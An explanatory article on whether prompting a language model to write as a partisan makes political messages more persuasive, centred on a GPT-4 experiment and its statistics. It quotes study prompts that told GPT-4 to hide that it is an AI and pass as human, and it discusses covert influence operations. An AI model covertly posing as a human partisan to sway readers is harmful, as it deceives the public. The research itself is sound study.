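# Partisan role-play prompting and the persuasiveness of language models

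## What partisan role-play prompting is and why it was expected to persuade

Partisan role-play prompting means telling a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write with the language and beliefs of a political party's supporter, then asking it to argue for a political position. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "partisan role-play" and reported the only experiment that tests it directly. In that experiment, the role-play messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4 were not significantly more persuasive on average than those it wrote in response to an ordinary request.

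There were good reasons to expect a different result. Psychologists had long reported that people go along more readily with those who seem similar to them, and that arguments are more persuasive when they appeal to values the audience already holds. A model that can write as a Democrat or a Republican on request seemed able to both sound similar to its readers and appeal to their values.

An operator usually gives a language model its instructions in two parts. The system message comes first and sets rules for the whole exchange, such as the character the model should adopt or the subjects it should avoid. The user prompt contains the particular request. Suppose a campaigner wants an argument of about 150 words to persuade someone that the United States should build more nuclear power plants. A plain prompt contains only that request. For partisan role-play, the campaigner keeps the request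 word for word and adds a system message such as "take on the language and beliefs of a committed Republican." Every version argues for building more plants, but the reasons might differ. The plain prompt might produce a paragraph on reliable supply and low emissions. The Republican version might emphasize energy independence and regulators who obstruct American engineers, while a Democratic version might open with the climate and union jobs.

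If the model's assumed party is the reader's own, the role-play is aligned. If it is the opposing party, the role-play is misaligned.

### Voice, party, values and reader

Four things tend to travel together in real political speech, and it is easy to credit one of them with the effect of another. Each would look different in a message about nuclear power:

- Sounding like a partisan is a matter of vocabulary, tone and favorite complaints. The writer never mentions a party, but a reader might guess it.
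- Announcing a party means saying so: "as a lifelong Republican, I want more reactors." Political scientists call such an explicit signal a party cue.
- Appealing to a party's values means resting the case on something its supporters care about, for instance national strength. A writer can do this in a perfectly neutral voice.
- Tailoring uses facts about one reader. A message might mention the jobs a plant would bring to the county where that reader lives.

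Hackenburg and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to avoid overt party cues in every condition, because earlier research had found such cues persuasive on their own. They did not try to separate the effect of a partisan voice from the effect of partisan values. A model that takes on a party's beliefs will tend to draw on the party's values too, and the researchers expected any gain to come from similarity and values together. Later experiments change the values, the personal details or what people are told about an AI's political bias more or less one at a time, which helps show what role-play itself could contribute.

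### The worry about covert partisans

People posed as partisans in writing long before language models could do it for them. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts under invented American identities. Hackenburg and colleagues open their paper with this case, in which thousands of automated accounts posed as liberal voters and tried to dissuade other liberals from supporting Hillary Clinton. A language model can produce posts like these in bulk, in whichever voice the operator wants.

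The Russian posts probably did not change many minds. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and matched their answers to the posts that had appeared in their feeds. One percent of these users accounted for 70 percent of all exposures to the Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, and most were already likely to vote for Donald Trump. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in users' positions on the issues, perceptions of polarization or votes.

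The study provides only limited evidence about role-play, though. It covers only Twitter, and the researchers did not assign people to see the posts, so heavy viewers may have differed from light ones in ways the survey did not capture. The main analysis also counts all the Russian posts together, whatever identity the account had assumed, so it cannot show whether posing as a liberal helps to persuade liberals. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly complain that most research on influence operations catalogs the identities that operatives adopted without measuring the effect of adopting them.

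### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers measure that effect with a randomized experiment. They recruit hundreds or thousands of people, often through paid survey platforms, and randomly assign each person to a group. One group reads a message, while a control group reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then rates their agreement with a statement, typically on a scale from 0 to 100. Because assignment is random, the groups should start out roughly alike in party, age and other traits, so researchers can attribute a difference in their average ratings to the message. That difference is the persuasive effect. An effect of 3 means that readers ended up, on average, 3 points closer to the message's position than the control group.

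Chance never balances the groups perfectly, so researchers report a 95 percent confidence interval around the gap. For two groups of *n* people each, whose ratings have a standard deviation of *s* points (a measure of how widely they spread), the interval is approximately

$$(\text{mean}_A - \text{mean}_B) \pm 1.96\, s\sqrt{2/n}$$

If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true difference. When the interval excludes zero, they call the difference statistically significant.

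An interval that includes zero does not prove that the true gap is zero. Suppose 500 people read a role-played message and average 58, another 500 read a plain one and average 56, and the standard deviation is 30. The gap is 2 points, with an interval from about −1.7 to 5.7. The gap is not significant, but the data are as consistent with a true advantage of 5 points as with a slight disadvantage. With 5,000 people in each group, the same gap would be significant, with an interval from about 0.8 to 3.2.

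This problem is worse for role-play than for persuasion research in general, because the relevant comparison is between two messages that may both persuade. The difference in effect between two decent arguments is usually smaller than the difference between an argument and no message, and detecting a difference half the size takes about four times as many people.

Researchers can use equivalence testing to argue that an effect is absent or negligible. They name the smallest effect worth caring about and test whether they can rule out effects at least that large. Eady and colleagues did this for 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarization, and ruled out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one. This bound is meaningful but loose by the standards of message experiments. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.2 standard deviations is 6 points.

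### The similarity principle

According to the similarity principle, people are more easily persuaded by someone they see as like themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues trace it to a long line of work in social psychology, including Robert Cialdini's textbook *Influence*. Some of the experiments in that work used very slight similarities. In *What a Coincidence!*, Burger, Messian and colleagues (2004) found that undergraduates were more likely to comply with a request when they believed the person asking had the same birthday, the same first name or similar fingerprints. Compliance did not rise when they believed the shared feature was common, or when they shared it with someone other than the requester.

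These results are only weak evidence that role-play would persuade, because doing someone a favor differs from changing one's mind about immigration. Party membership is also very common, which on these results might weaken its effect, though a party surely means more to most of its supporters than a fingerprint does. And the undergraduates believed in the resemblance before they decided how to respond, whereas someone who reads a role-played message without party cues has to notice the resemblance from the phrasing, and may not.

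### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds, usually when that audience tends to oppose the position. Research on it relies on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). In surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and conservatives put more on loyalty, authority and sanctity. To reach conservatives, an advocate of same-sex marriage would therefore describe gay Americans as proud and patriotic, and say less about equal rights.

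In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) reviewed about a decade of such studies, all of which used messages written by people. In one study, liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help overcome inequality and discrimination than after reading the usual patriotic argument. In a sample of registered California voters, arguments for legalizing undocumented immigrants persuaded conservatives only when the arguments appealed to family unity.

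In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Voelkel and Feinberg (2017) showed 397 Americans a short message against Donald Trump ten weeks before the 2016 election. Half the messages appealed to loyalty and accused Trump of dodging the draft during the Vietnam War. The others appealed to fairness and accused him of discriminating against Muslims. Conservatives who read the fairness message put their likelihood of voting for Trump at 74.62 out of 100 on average, compared with 55.75 for those who read the loyalty message. The gap of almost 19 points had a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.14 to 31.61. Moderates and liberals showed no significant difference.

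Nineteen points is a very large gap for a single short message, but the estimate comes from 85 conservatives, so the interval is wide. A second study, which used messages against Hillary Clinton, had weaker results. Liberals who read the fairness message rated their likelihood of voting for Clinton about 13 points lower than liberals who read the loyalty message, but they were just as ready to accept Clinton as president. The test of whether the framing's effect differed across ideological groups was not significant.

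Neither study had a control group, so the loyalty message may have pushed conservatives away from Trump, or the fairness message may have annoyed them and strengthened their support for him. Voelkel and Feinberg acknowledged the problem and pointed to earlier reframing experiments that had controls and were consistent with their interpretation. The messages also differed in their accusations, not only their values, and a conservative might simply think draft-dodging is the worse charge.

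Still, readers of this literature in 2023 had reason to expect some persuasive benefit from role-play, especially because people seldom reframe arguments on their own. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, cite an earlier finding that fewer than 10 percent of participants appealed to their opponents' values when writing to persuade them. In their own study, 73 percent of 249 American liberals chose an environmental message based on conservative values when it was already written for them. Those who rejected it tended to want to stay true to their own beliefs. A language model can write such messages for a campaigner on request.

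Similarity and reframing may also overlap. Feinberg and Willer think reframing works mainly because readers see the argument as matching their own convictions, but they add that a reframed message may also signal that its source belongs to the reader's group. Their example is a 2016 study by Wolsko and colleagues, in which environmental appeals to conservative values persuaded conservatives largely because those readers took the source to be conservative. If that is how reframing works, imitating a party's supporter is an obvious strategy. But their review also includes evidence that reframing can work without shared membership. In a nationally representative study, conservatives supported a Democratic presidential candidate who spoke of patriotism and tradition more than one who spoke of social justice, even though they knew the candidate's party.

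The case for moral reframing has weakened since. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the Wolsko study, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, by Voit and colleagues in 2026. It records the attempt as failed because appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla list several other papers that found no effect or a partial one. Feinberg and Willer had suggested that some of the earlier failures came from messages that did not connect the policy strongly enough to the audience's values. That may be right, but it could explain almost any failure unless researchers say beforehand what a well-made message looks like.

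The largest tests are recent. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and their persuasiveness varied little by party. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*, an appeal to keep American land pure was among the stronger ones. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents, and appeals to values such as purity and sanctity again ranked among the most effective. Moral foundations theory treats purity as a mainly conservative concern, so if the purity message moves Democrats about as much as Republicans, a match with conservative values is a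 poor explanation of its apparent success.

If a whole message using the best-known strategies has an effect of 1 to 4 points, aligned role-play probably adds less, because it only changes the voice of a message that already persuades. An experiment would need thousands of participants to detect an effect that small.

Going by party also risks misjudging what a person values. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) examined what 3,455 participants in three experiments valued most. For most liberals and most conservatives, it was care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's top value helped modestly across the political spectrum, but messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives. A campaigner who has a model write as a generic Republican is guessing the top value of every Republican who reads the result.

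## The GPT-4 experiment that compared role-play with a plain prompt

Hackenburg and colleagues collected their data in late 2023 and published the results in *AI & Society* in July 2025. They tested whether a political message persuades better when GPT-4 writes it in the voice of the reader's own party. They compared this aligned role-play with a plain prompt, to see whether a campaigner gains anything by giving the model a party, and with misaligned role-play, to see whether it matters which party the model assumes. They pre-registered both comparisons, committing to the analysis in advance, and collected messages from political consultants as a human benchmark.

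### Participants, issues and groups

The sample included 2,501 Republicans and 2,454 Democrats, for a total of 4,955 US adults. About three quarters came from Prolific and the rest from Lucid, both online platforms that supply survey participants. The sample had no independents, so the results provide no evidence about people who identify with neither main party.

The researchers chose three polarizing issues and wrote a statement and its opposite for each:

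- Vaccine mandates are (or are not) a good response to global pandemics.
- US elections are (or are not) rigged.
- Deportations are (or are not) a good solution to illegal immigration.

Every statement began with "for the most part." A "for" message argued that mandates are good, that elections are rigged or that deportations are good, and an "against" message argued the opposite.

The experiment randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, where they stayed for every issue. The control group answered the questions without reading any messages. Participants in the other eight groups read one message on each issue. Each of these groups had one of four kinds of author (a consultant, GPT-4 with a plain prompt, GPT-4 as a Democrat, or GPT-4 as a Republican) and one of the two directions.

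This arrangement produced odd combinations of positions. People in the "Republican, for" group read three messages in a Republican voice, arguing for vaccine mandates, the view that elections are rigged, and deportations. Few Republicans hold all three positions, and even fewer Democrats do. The "against" groups read a similarly mixed set. A reader who noticed a Republican tone in the message on deportations might have doubted that impression after reading the one on mandates.

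There were three messages for each combination of author, issue and direction, and each participant saw one of the three at random. Hackenburg and colleagues report 81 messages in total, which is three messages times three issues times nine groups. But the control group read no messages, so the design needs only 72: 18 from the consultants, 18 from GPT-4 with the plain prompt and 36 from GPT-4 in role-play. Hackenburg and colleagues have posted the messages in a public repository, but there is no count on its front page to confirm either number.

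After each message, participants answered four questions about the issue on scales from 0 to 100, then guessed the author's party. So from the second message onward, they knew the researchers were interested in the author's party and may have read more suspiciously.

Hackenburg and colleagues print two versions of the questions in their supplement. One has four questions per issue, including whether elections are rigged. The other has five, including whether people should question the legitimacy of elections, which is a milder idea. Participants probably saw the version with four questions, because it appears in the full survey and matches the description in the paper.

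### The two prompts

The user prompt was the same in the role-play and plain conditions. It asked for an argument of around 187 words that would persuade someone to agree with the given statement, and no other text. The researchers set this length to match the consultants' average message. GPT-4 averaged about 171 words with the plain prompt and 172 to 174 in role-play, so length can't explain a difference in persuasiveness between the two.

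The system messages differed. The plain condition had a short one, which told GPT-4 not to disclose that it was an AI and to "attempt to be perceived as a human." The role-play condition included those instructions and added several more:

- Assume the language and beliefs of a "partisan American Democrat" or a "partisan American Republican."
- Argue for the requested position even if the party does not traditionally hold it.
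- Avoid cues that would reveal the party, and do not overtly mention liberals or conservatives.
- Select the arguments that a supporter of the party would find persuasive.

In half of the role-play messages, GPT-4 had to argue against the usual view of the party it was playing. Republicans tend to favor three of the six positions (elections are rigged, deportations are good, mandates are bad), and Democrats tend to favor the opposite three. For example, GPT-4 had to argue as a Democrat that elections are rigged, and as a Republican that deportations are a poor solution to illegal immigration. Research on moral reframing gives a reason to expect an advantage from aligned role-play on positions like these, which readers usually resist. There is much less reason to expect one when GPT-4, writing as a Republican, tells Republicans that deportations are good, because many of them already agree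 and some will have little room left to move on a 100-point scale. The average result combines both situations.

The instruction about selecting arguments makes the treatment broader than the name "role-play" suggests. When the assumed party is the reader's own, the instruction amounts to telling GPT-4 who the audience is. A large advantage for role-play would therefore have been hard to interpret, because it could have come from the assumed identity or from knowing the audience. A null result is easier to interpret in this respect, because it means the identity and the instruction together failed to produce a clear gain.

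Hackenburg and colleagues write that they told GPT-4 to avoid overt party cues in every condition, but the system message they print for the plain condition contains no such instruction. This probably made little difference, because GPT-4 had no assigned party to reveal in that condition. Still, only the role-play prompts barred it from mentioning liberals or conservatives.

Aligned role-play and the plain prompt produced different texts, so the comparison between them includes the effect of every extra instruction in the system message. Aligned and misaligned role-play used the same 36 texts. A message that GPT-4 wrote as a Democrat counts as aligned when a Democrat reads it and as misaligned when a Republican does. If GPT-4 wrote better prose as a Democrat, that advantage would raise both conditions equally and cancel out in the comparison. The comparison with misaligned role-play is therefore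 the cleaner test of the similarity principle. A campaigner would be more interested in the comparison with the plain prompt, which measures whether aligned role-play makes messages more persuasive than simply asking for them.

### How to read the signs

The researchers measured support for the "for" version of a statement even when the message argued against it. For example, a message arguing that elections are not rigged succeeds if it lowers support for the claim that they are. For an "against" message, a negative difference therefore means that aligned role-play persuaded more.

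Suppose support for deportations averages 42 among people who have read a plain message against deportations, and 40 among people who have read an aligned role-play message. The difference is −2, so role-play was 2 points more persuasive. If the role-play readers had averaged 44, the difference would be +2, and role-play would have been 2 points less persuasive.

On elections, aligned role-play was 2.55 points more persuasive than the plain prompt when the messages argued that elections are rigged, and 2.44 points less persuasive when they argued that elections are not rigged. In both cases, people who read the role-play messages ended up more inclined to think that elections are rigged than people who read the plain-prompt messages. Hackenburg and colleagues remark that the second effect is similar in size, which could mislead a quick reader, because by their own convention it means that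 role-play did worse.

The estimates come from linear mixed-effects models, a type of regression that allows for several answers from the same person. For the comparison with the plain prompt, the model for each direction has roughly this form:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{aligned}_i + \beta_2\,\text{misaligned}_i + \gamma\,\text{party}_i + \delta_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person *i*'s support on issue *j*. The terms *aligned* and *misaligned* equal 1 for people who read that kind of message and 0 for everyone else, so the plain prompt is the baseline and $\beta_1$ is the difference between aligned role-play and that baseline. The model adjusts for the reader's party and the issue. The term $u_i$ is person *i*'s general tendency to give high or low answers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation.

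The table reverses the signs for "against" messages, so a positive number always means aligned role-play persuaded more. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if there were no true difference.

| Position the message argued for | Aligned vs. plain prompt | P | Aligned vs. misaligned | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elections are rigged | +2.55 | 0.024 | +4.26 | <0.001 |
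| Elections are not rigged | −2.44 | 0.086 | −0.55 | 0.693 |
| Deportations are a good solution | +1.48 | 0.307 | +1.21 | 0.371 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.06 | 0.294 | −1.41 | 0.316 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 | 0.835 | −0.34 | 0.828 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | −0.33 | 0.841 | +3.69 | <0.001 |
| All "for" messages | +1.23 | 0.258 | +1.71 | 0.112 |
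| All "against" messages | −1.28 | 0.244 | +0.58 | 0.600 |

### Aligned role-play against the plain prompt

The paper's two main results are the differences between aligned role-play and the plain prompt, which were 1.23 points for the "for" messages (P = 0.258) and 1.28 points for the "against" messages (P = 0.244). Neither difference is significant. With the signs reversed where necessary, role-play did slightly better than the plain prompt for one set of messages and slightly worse for the other.

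Hackenburg and colleagues don't report a combined estimate for both directions, so the one below is calculated from their published numbers.

First, recover the standard errors. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray from the true value by chance, and a P value shows how many standard errors separate the estimate from zero. A P value of 0.258 corresponds to 1.13 standard errors, and one of 0.244 corresponds to 1.165. This gives

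$$\text{SE}_{\text{for}} = \frac{1.23}{1.13} \approx 1.09 \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{against}} = \frac{1.28}{1.165} \approx 1.10$$

Next, reverse the sign of the "against" estimate and take the average:

$$\frac{1.23 + (-1.28)}{2} \approx -0.03$$

Different people read the "for" and "against" messages, so the two errors are independent, and the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1.09^2 + 1.10^2}}{2} \approx 0.77$$

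The 95 percent confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −1.5 to +1.5 points.

The combined estimate is more informative than either published estimate. On the "for" messages alone, the interval runs from about −0.9 to +3.4 points, so a gain of 3 points is plausible. With both directions combined, an average gain of 3 points looks very unlikely, but a gain or loss of 1 point remains possible.

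Combining the directions also removes the effect of an arbitrary choice of wording. The researchers could just as well have written the election statement as "elections are fair," which would have swapped the two election results between "for" and "against." The recoded averages would then have been about −0.4 and +0.4 rather than +1.2 and −1.3, but the combined average would have been the same.

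The overall result is an average over six positions on three issues. For an operator who cares only about persuading people that elections are rigged, the relevant result is that position's row in the table, where the evidence is more mixed.

### Aligned against misaligned role-play

The reader's party mattered little on average. Aligned messages were more persuasive than misaligned ones by 1.71 points in the "for" direction (P = 0.112) and by 0.58 points in the "against" direction (reported as −0.58, P = 0.600). Combining the two as before gives an advantage of about 1.1 points, with an interval from −0.4 to +2.7.

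This is weak evidence for a small alignment effect. Aligned role-play did about as well as the plain prompt, so an alignment effect of 1.1 points would mean that misaligned role-play did about 1 point worse than the plain prompt. Role-play may therefore make a message slightly less persuasive when the model writes as the opposing party, and it doesn't help when the model writes as the reader's own party.

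The message against vaccine mandates is the clearest example. Aligned role-play was 3.69 points more persuasive than misaligned role-play, one of the two significant alignment effects in the table, but it was no more persuasive than the plain prompt. The gap seems to come almost entirely from the misaligned messages, which must have been about 4 points less persuasive than the plain ones.

The other significant effect is on the claim that elections are rigged, where aligned role-play beat misaligned role-play by 4.26 points. Part of this gap does look like a gain from aligned role-play, because aligned messages also beat plain ones by 2.55 points.

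If this reading is right, it is a problem for anyone who posts role-played messages in public. A post on an open social network reaches supporters of both parties, and a voice that makes the message more persuasive to one party's supporters may make it less persuasive to the other's. The plain prompt would be the safer choice unless the operator can control who sees the message.

### Which exceptions hold up

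With enough tests, some results will look significant by chance. The usual threshold of P < 0.05 allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each test. Across six independent tests with no true effects, the risk of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

Hackenburg and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With three issues and two directions, there were six tests, so the threshold fell from 0.05 to about 0.008.

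Both large alignment effects remain significant under this stricter threshold. Their P values are below 0.001, so they would also pass the cutoff of about 0.002 that would apply if the correction covered all 24 models in the pre-registered plan and the consultant comparisons. The advantage of aligned role-play over the plain prompt on rigged elections (P = 0.024) is no longer significant. None of the six issue-level comparisons between aligned role-play and the plain prompt passes the corrected threshold.

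Hackenburg and colleagues report another exception only in the supplement. Aligned role-play was 3.71 points more effective than the plain prompt at persuading Democrats that elections are rigged (P < 0.001), and this result remained significant after the correction. This is the study's only clear gain from role-play over a plain prompt. It also fits the idea of moral reframing, because Democrats usually reject this claim and GPT-4 was making it in their own party's terms.

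This finding calls for caution because the supplement highlights results for Democrats without giving a full set of results for both parties on every position. For the two other positions that Democrats would usually oppose, it reports that aligned role-play beat the consultants but mentions no advantage over the plain prompt. The Democrats' gain may also not have been unusual. The average gain for both parties on this position was 2.55 points, so if Democrats gained 3.71, Republicans must have gained about 1.4, assuming the two parties count equally. The published results don't include a test of whether those two gains differ.

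Aligned role-play was on average 3.1 points more persuasive than misaligned role-play on the three positions that Republicans tend to favor, but 0.8 points less persuasive on the three that Democrats tend to favor. The comparison with the plain prompt shows a similar pattern, with averages of +1.2 and −1.3 points respectively. The researchers did not plan to group the positions by party, so it makes sense to treat this pattern as a hypothesis for another experiment.

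If the pattern is real, there are at least two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have been good at finding reasons for Democrats to accept conservative conclusions, but not at finding reasons for Republicans to accept liberal ones. Or the difference may come from the prompts, because the role-play system message told GPT-4 to argue for the position even when it didn't suit the party, and the plain one did not. If GPT-4 hedged when asked plainly to argue that elections are rigged, the extra instruction might have produced a more forceful message, whether or not it sounded partisan. This could explain an advantage over the plain prompt but not over misaligned role-play, which included the same instruction. Counting the hedges in the published messages would be a first step in checking this explanation.

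### How small an effect the experiment could detect

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated their study's power by simulating 1,000 experiments. They assumed a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = 0.1) and 1,666 participants who each gave three answers. About 86 percent of the simulations gave a significant result.

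This figure is probably too optimistic for the role-play comparisons. The researchers simulated 1,666 people, about a third of the planned 5,000, because most of their tests involve three of the nine groups. The simulation split these people into two halves of about 833. In the real experiment, each direction had three GPT-4 groups of about 550 people, one for the plain prompt and two for role-play. Half of the people in the role-play groups read misaligned messages, so they don't help to estimate the effect of aligned ones. The actual comparison is therefore between two sets of about 550 people.

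Smaller groups increase the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{833/550}$, or about 1.23, which lowers the power to detect the same effect from 86 percent to roughly 70 percent.

The P values imply a standard error of 1.1 points. With that standard error, a true difference has to be about 3.1 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it in one direction. If aligned role-play were truly 1 point better than the plain prompt, the study would have found a significant difference only about 15 percent of the time. If it were 2 points better, the study would still have missed the difference more than half the time.

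Combining both directions lowers the smallest difference the study could reliably detect to about 2.2 points. That is still large for the effect of a change of voice, since whole climate messages shifted attitudes by only 1 to 4 points.

The researchers could have measured the effect more precisely with the same number of people by asking for their opinions before the message as well as after it. People differ far more in their starting opinions than in how much they move, and researchers can use the earlier answers to remove most of that variation. If the correlation between the two answers is $\rho$, the standard error is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to 60 percent of its original size, equivalent to having 2.8 times as many participants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes later experiments that used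 this design, asking the same attitude questions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after each participant encountered the AI.

### Three messages per group

The experiment's precision depends on the number of messages tested as well as the number of participants. GPT-4 writes a different message each time it receives the same prompt, and some versions will be more persuasive than others. The experiment tested only three messages for each combination of prompt, issue and direction, which makes it harder for a campaigner to judge how well a prompt works in general.

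Hackenburg and colleagues describe models that account for differences between participants but mention no adjustment for differences between individual messages. Their P values therefore apply to the particular messages they used, and are too small for claims about new messages generated from the same prompts.

How much this matters depends on how widely the messages vary, which the published results don't say. Suppose that messages from the same prompt have persuasive effects with a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap between the average of three messages and the average of another three would then vary by luck alone with a standard deviation of

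$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

This is most serious for the finding about Democrats and rigged elections, which compares three role-play messages with three plain ones. Under this assumption, the gap of 3.71 points is at most 2.3 standard errors from zero, and it would need to be about 2.6 standard errors from zero to pass the corrected threshold. Recruiting more Democrats wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the messages. GPT-4 may have happened to write one very good argument in a Democratic voice, or one very bad one with the plain prompt.

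The combined comparison between aligned role-play and the plain prompt is less vulnerable because it draws on 36 role-play messages and 18 plain ones. The same assumption would widen its interval only from ±1.5 points to about ±1.9. The comparison between aligned and misaligned role-play is even less vulnerable because both conditions use the same messages. A message that is persuasive to every reader cannot create a false alignment effect, but one that happens to appeal to only one party could.

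### One prompt, no party labels and hard issues

Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one wording of the role-play instructions, which they list as a limitation because small changes in a prompt can change a model's output considerably. They also point out that a determined operator could generate hundreds of messages, test them on small audiences and keep only the best. The experiment measures the effect of an average first attempt, so it is a reasonable guide to casual use but probably understates what a well-funded campaign could achieve.

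The ban on party cues also limits the result. It was a sensible way to isolate the technique, but it removed the most obvious signal of similarity, which real influence operations can use. Readers correctly identified the assumed party only 46 percent of the time, so many may never have noticed which party's perspective the text was written from.

The evidence doesn't show whether the result applies to a campaign with open party labels. The researchers expect that overt cues could produce larger effects than those they measured.

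The choice of issues may also have kept the effects small. By late 2023, most Americans had firm views on vaccine mandates, deportations and election fraud and had heard many of the arguments. The researchers chose these issues because real influence operations tend to target them, but they acknowledge that messages might have larger effects on less polarized subjects. This wouldn't necessarily favor role-play, because a plain argument would probably also work better on an unfamiliar issue, and the gap between the two approaches might stay the same.

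Finally, participants read single messages and could not reply. A chatbot that plays a partisan over a long conversation has more chances to reveal its apparent sympathies and to slip into caricature. The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* randomly assigned people to a conversation or a static message. They also varied the model and tested eight rhetorical strategies, but did not repeat the comparison between a partisan identity and a plain prompt.

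### No replication on a newer model

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap because GPT-4 is old, and a newer model might imitate a partisan better. It might also write such good arguments with a plain prompt that role-play would add less.

Results about prompts may not carry over reliably from one model to another. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and the effect of a prompt that emphasized information depended heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues did not test partisan role-play, but given this variation, there is little reason to assume that it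 works the same way in all models.

The closest later experiment is in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026). Its system prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to take on a partisan identity and discuss a political topic that the participant had chosen. The chatbot played a member of either the participant's party or the opposing one, and it either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one aimed to correct the misperception that everyone in a party thinks alike, and the prompt told the model to do so, for instance by pointing out that some Democrats support stricter immigration policies. The chatbot had a partisan identity in all four conditions, so comparing them cannot show the effect of adding one to a plain prompt.

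A replication could also test separately the elements of role-play that Hackenburg and colleagues combined, for example by adapting the method in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*. In that experiment, respondents described their position on an issue, and a language model wrote a reply from a fictitious social media user. The researchers varied four features of the reply independently and used a separate prompt to write one or two sentences for each, so that changing the tone, for example, would not also change the evidence. An experiment on role-play could similarly keep the arguments fixed and change only the voice, or keep the voice neutral and change only the values.

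To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point advantage for aligned role-play over a plain prompt, such a study would need about 10,000 people in those two conditions alone if it used the 2023 design. The 2023 experiment had roughly 2,200. Asking for people's opinions before they read a message as well as after could reduce the number needed to about 3,700, if the correlation between the two answers were 0.8. Adding messages is much easier than adding people, since a model can write hundreds in a few minutes, and the study would not need to rely on three.

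## Whether the role-played messages sounded partisan to readers

Readers have to notice a partisan voice before it can make an author seem similar to them. After participants answered the opinion questions about a message, Hackenburg and colleagues asked them which party its author most likely supported. The options were strong Democrat, moderate Democrat, independent, moderate Republican, strong Republican and other. This question was the manipulation check, which tests whether participants perceived what the experimenters meant to vary.

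Role-play made readers only about six percentage points more likely to attribute a message to the intended party. They attributed GPT-4's messages to a Democrat 51.1 percent of the time when it wrote as a Democrat and 44.8 percent of the time when it had a plain prompt. For Republicans, the figures were 41.6 percent with role-play and 35.4 percent without.

The overall recognition rate of 46 percent is the average of 51.1 and 41.6 percent. This rate overstates how recognizable the role-play was, because readers would have made most of the same guesses about a message written without role-play.

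The shift is probably real but small. For each kind of author, about 1,100 people read three messages apiece, which gives roughly 3,300 guesses. A six-point difference between two sets of that size is about five standard errors if every guess is independent, and about three if each person makes the same guess all three times.

Readers could also guess the author's party from the position a message argued for. Many Americans will assume that someone who argues that elections are rigged is a Republican, whatever the writing style. All eight consultants were Democrats, yet readers attributed their messages to a Republican 42.4 percent of the time and to a Democrat 40.6 percent of the time. Half of those messages argued for positions that Republicans tend to favor, so this near-even split is roughly what one would expect if readers judged by the position and ignored the style.

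If readers did guess this way, the averages combine two different kinds of message. When GPT-4 argued for deportations as a Republican, the voice and the position both suggested a Republican. When it argued against them as a Republican, the position suggested a Democrat, and readers may have trusted the position over the voice. The supplement breaks the guesses down by issue but not by position. Hackenburg and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could check this without a new experiment.

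### What a six-point shift could do

Suppose that believing an author shares your party makes a message 10 points more persuasive. That is a generous figure for a change of voice. Role-play gave this belief to only about 6 more readers in every 100, so the average gain across all readers would be

$$0.0625 \times 10 \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

The experiment had little chance of detecting a gain of 0.6 points. Even with both directions of argument combined, it could reliably detect only differences of about 2.2 points or more. Detecting the smaller gain with the same design would take about 12 times as many participants.

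The calculation also works in reverse. The combined results are consistent with an average gain of up to 1.5 points from aligned role-play. Dividing 1.5 by 0.0625 gives 24, so a shared party could add as much as 24 points among the readers who perceive it, and the experiment might still have detected no effect. This division, which economists call an instrumental-variables estimate, is valid only if role-play works entirely through readers' belief that they share a party with the writer, but role-play also changed the arguments. The 24 points therefore illustrate how loosely the experiment constrains the similarity principle and are not a reliable estimate of the effect.

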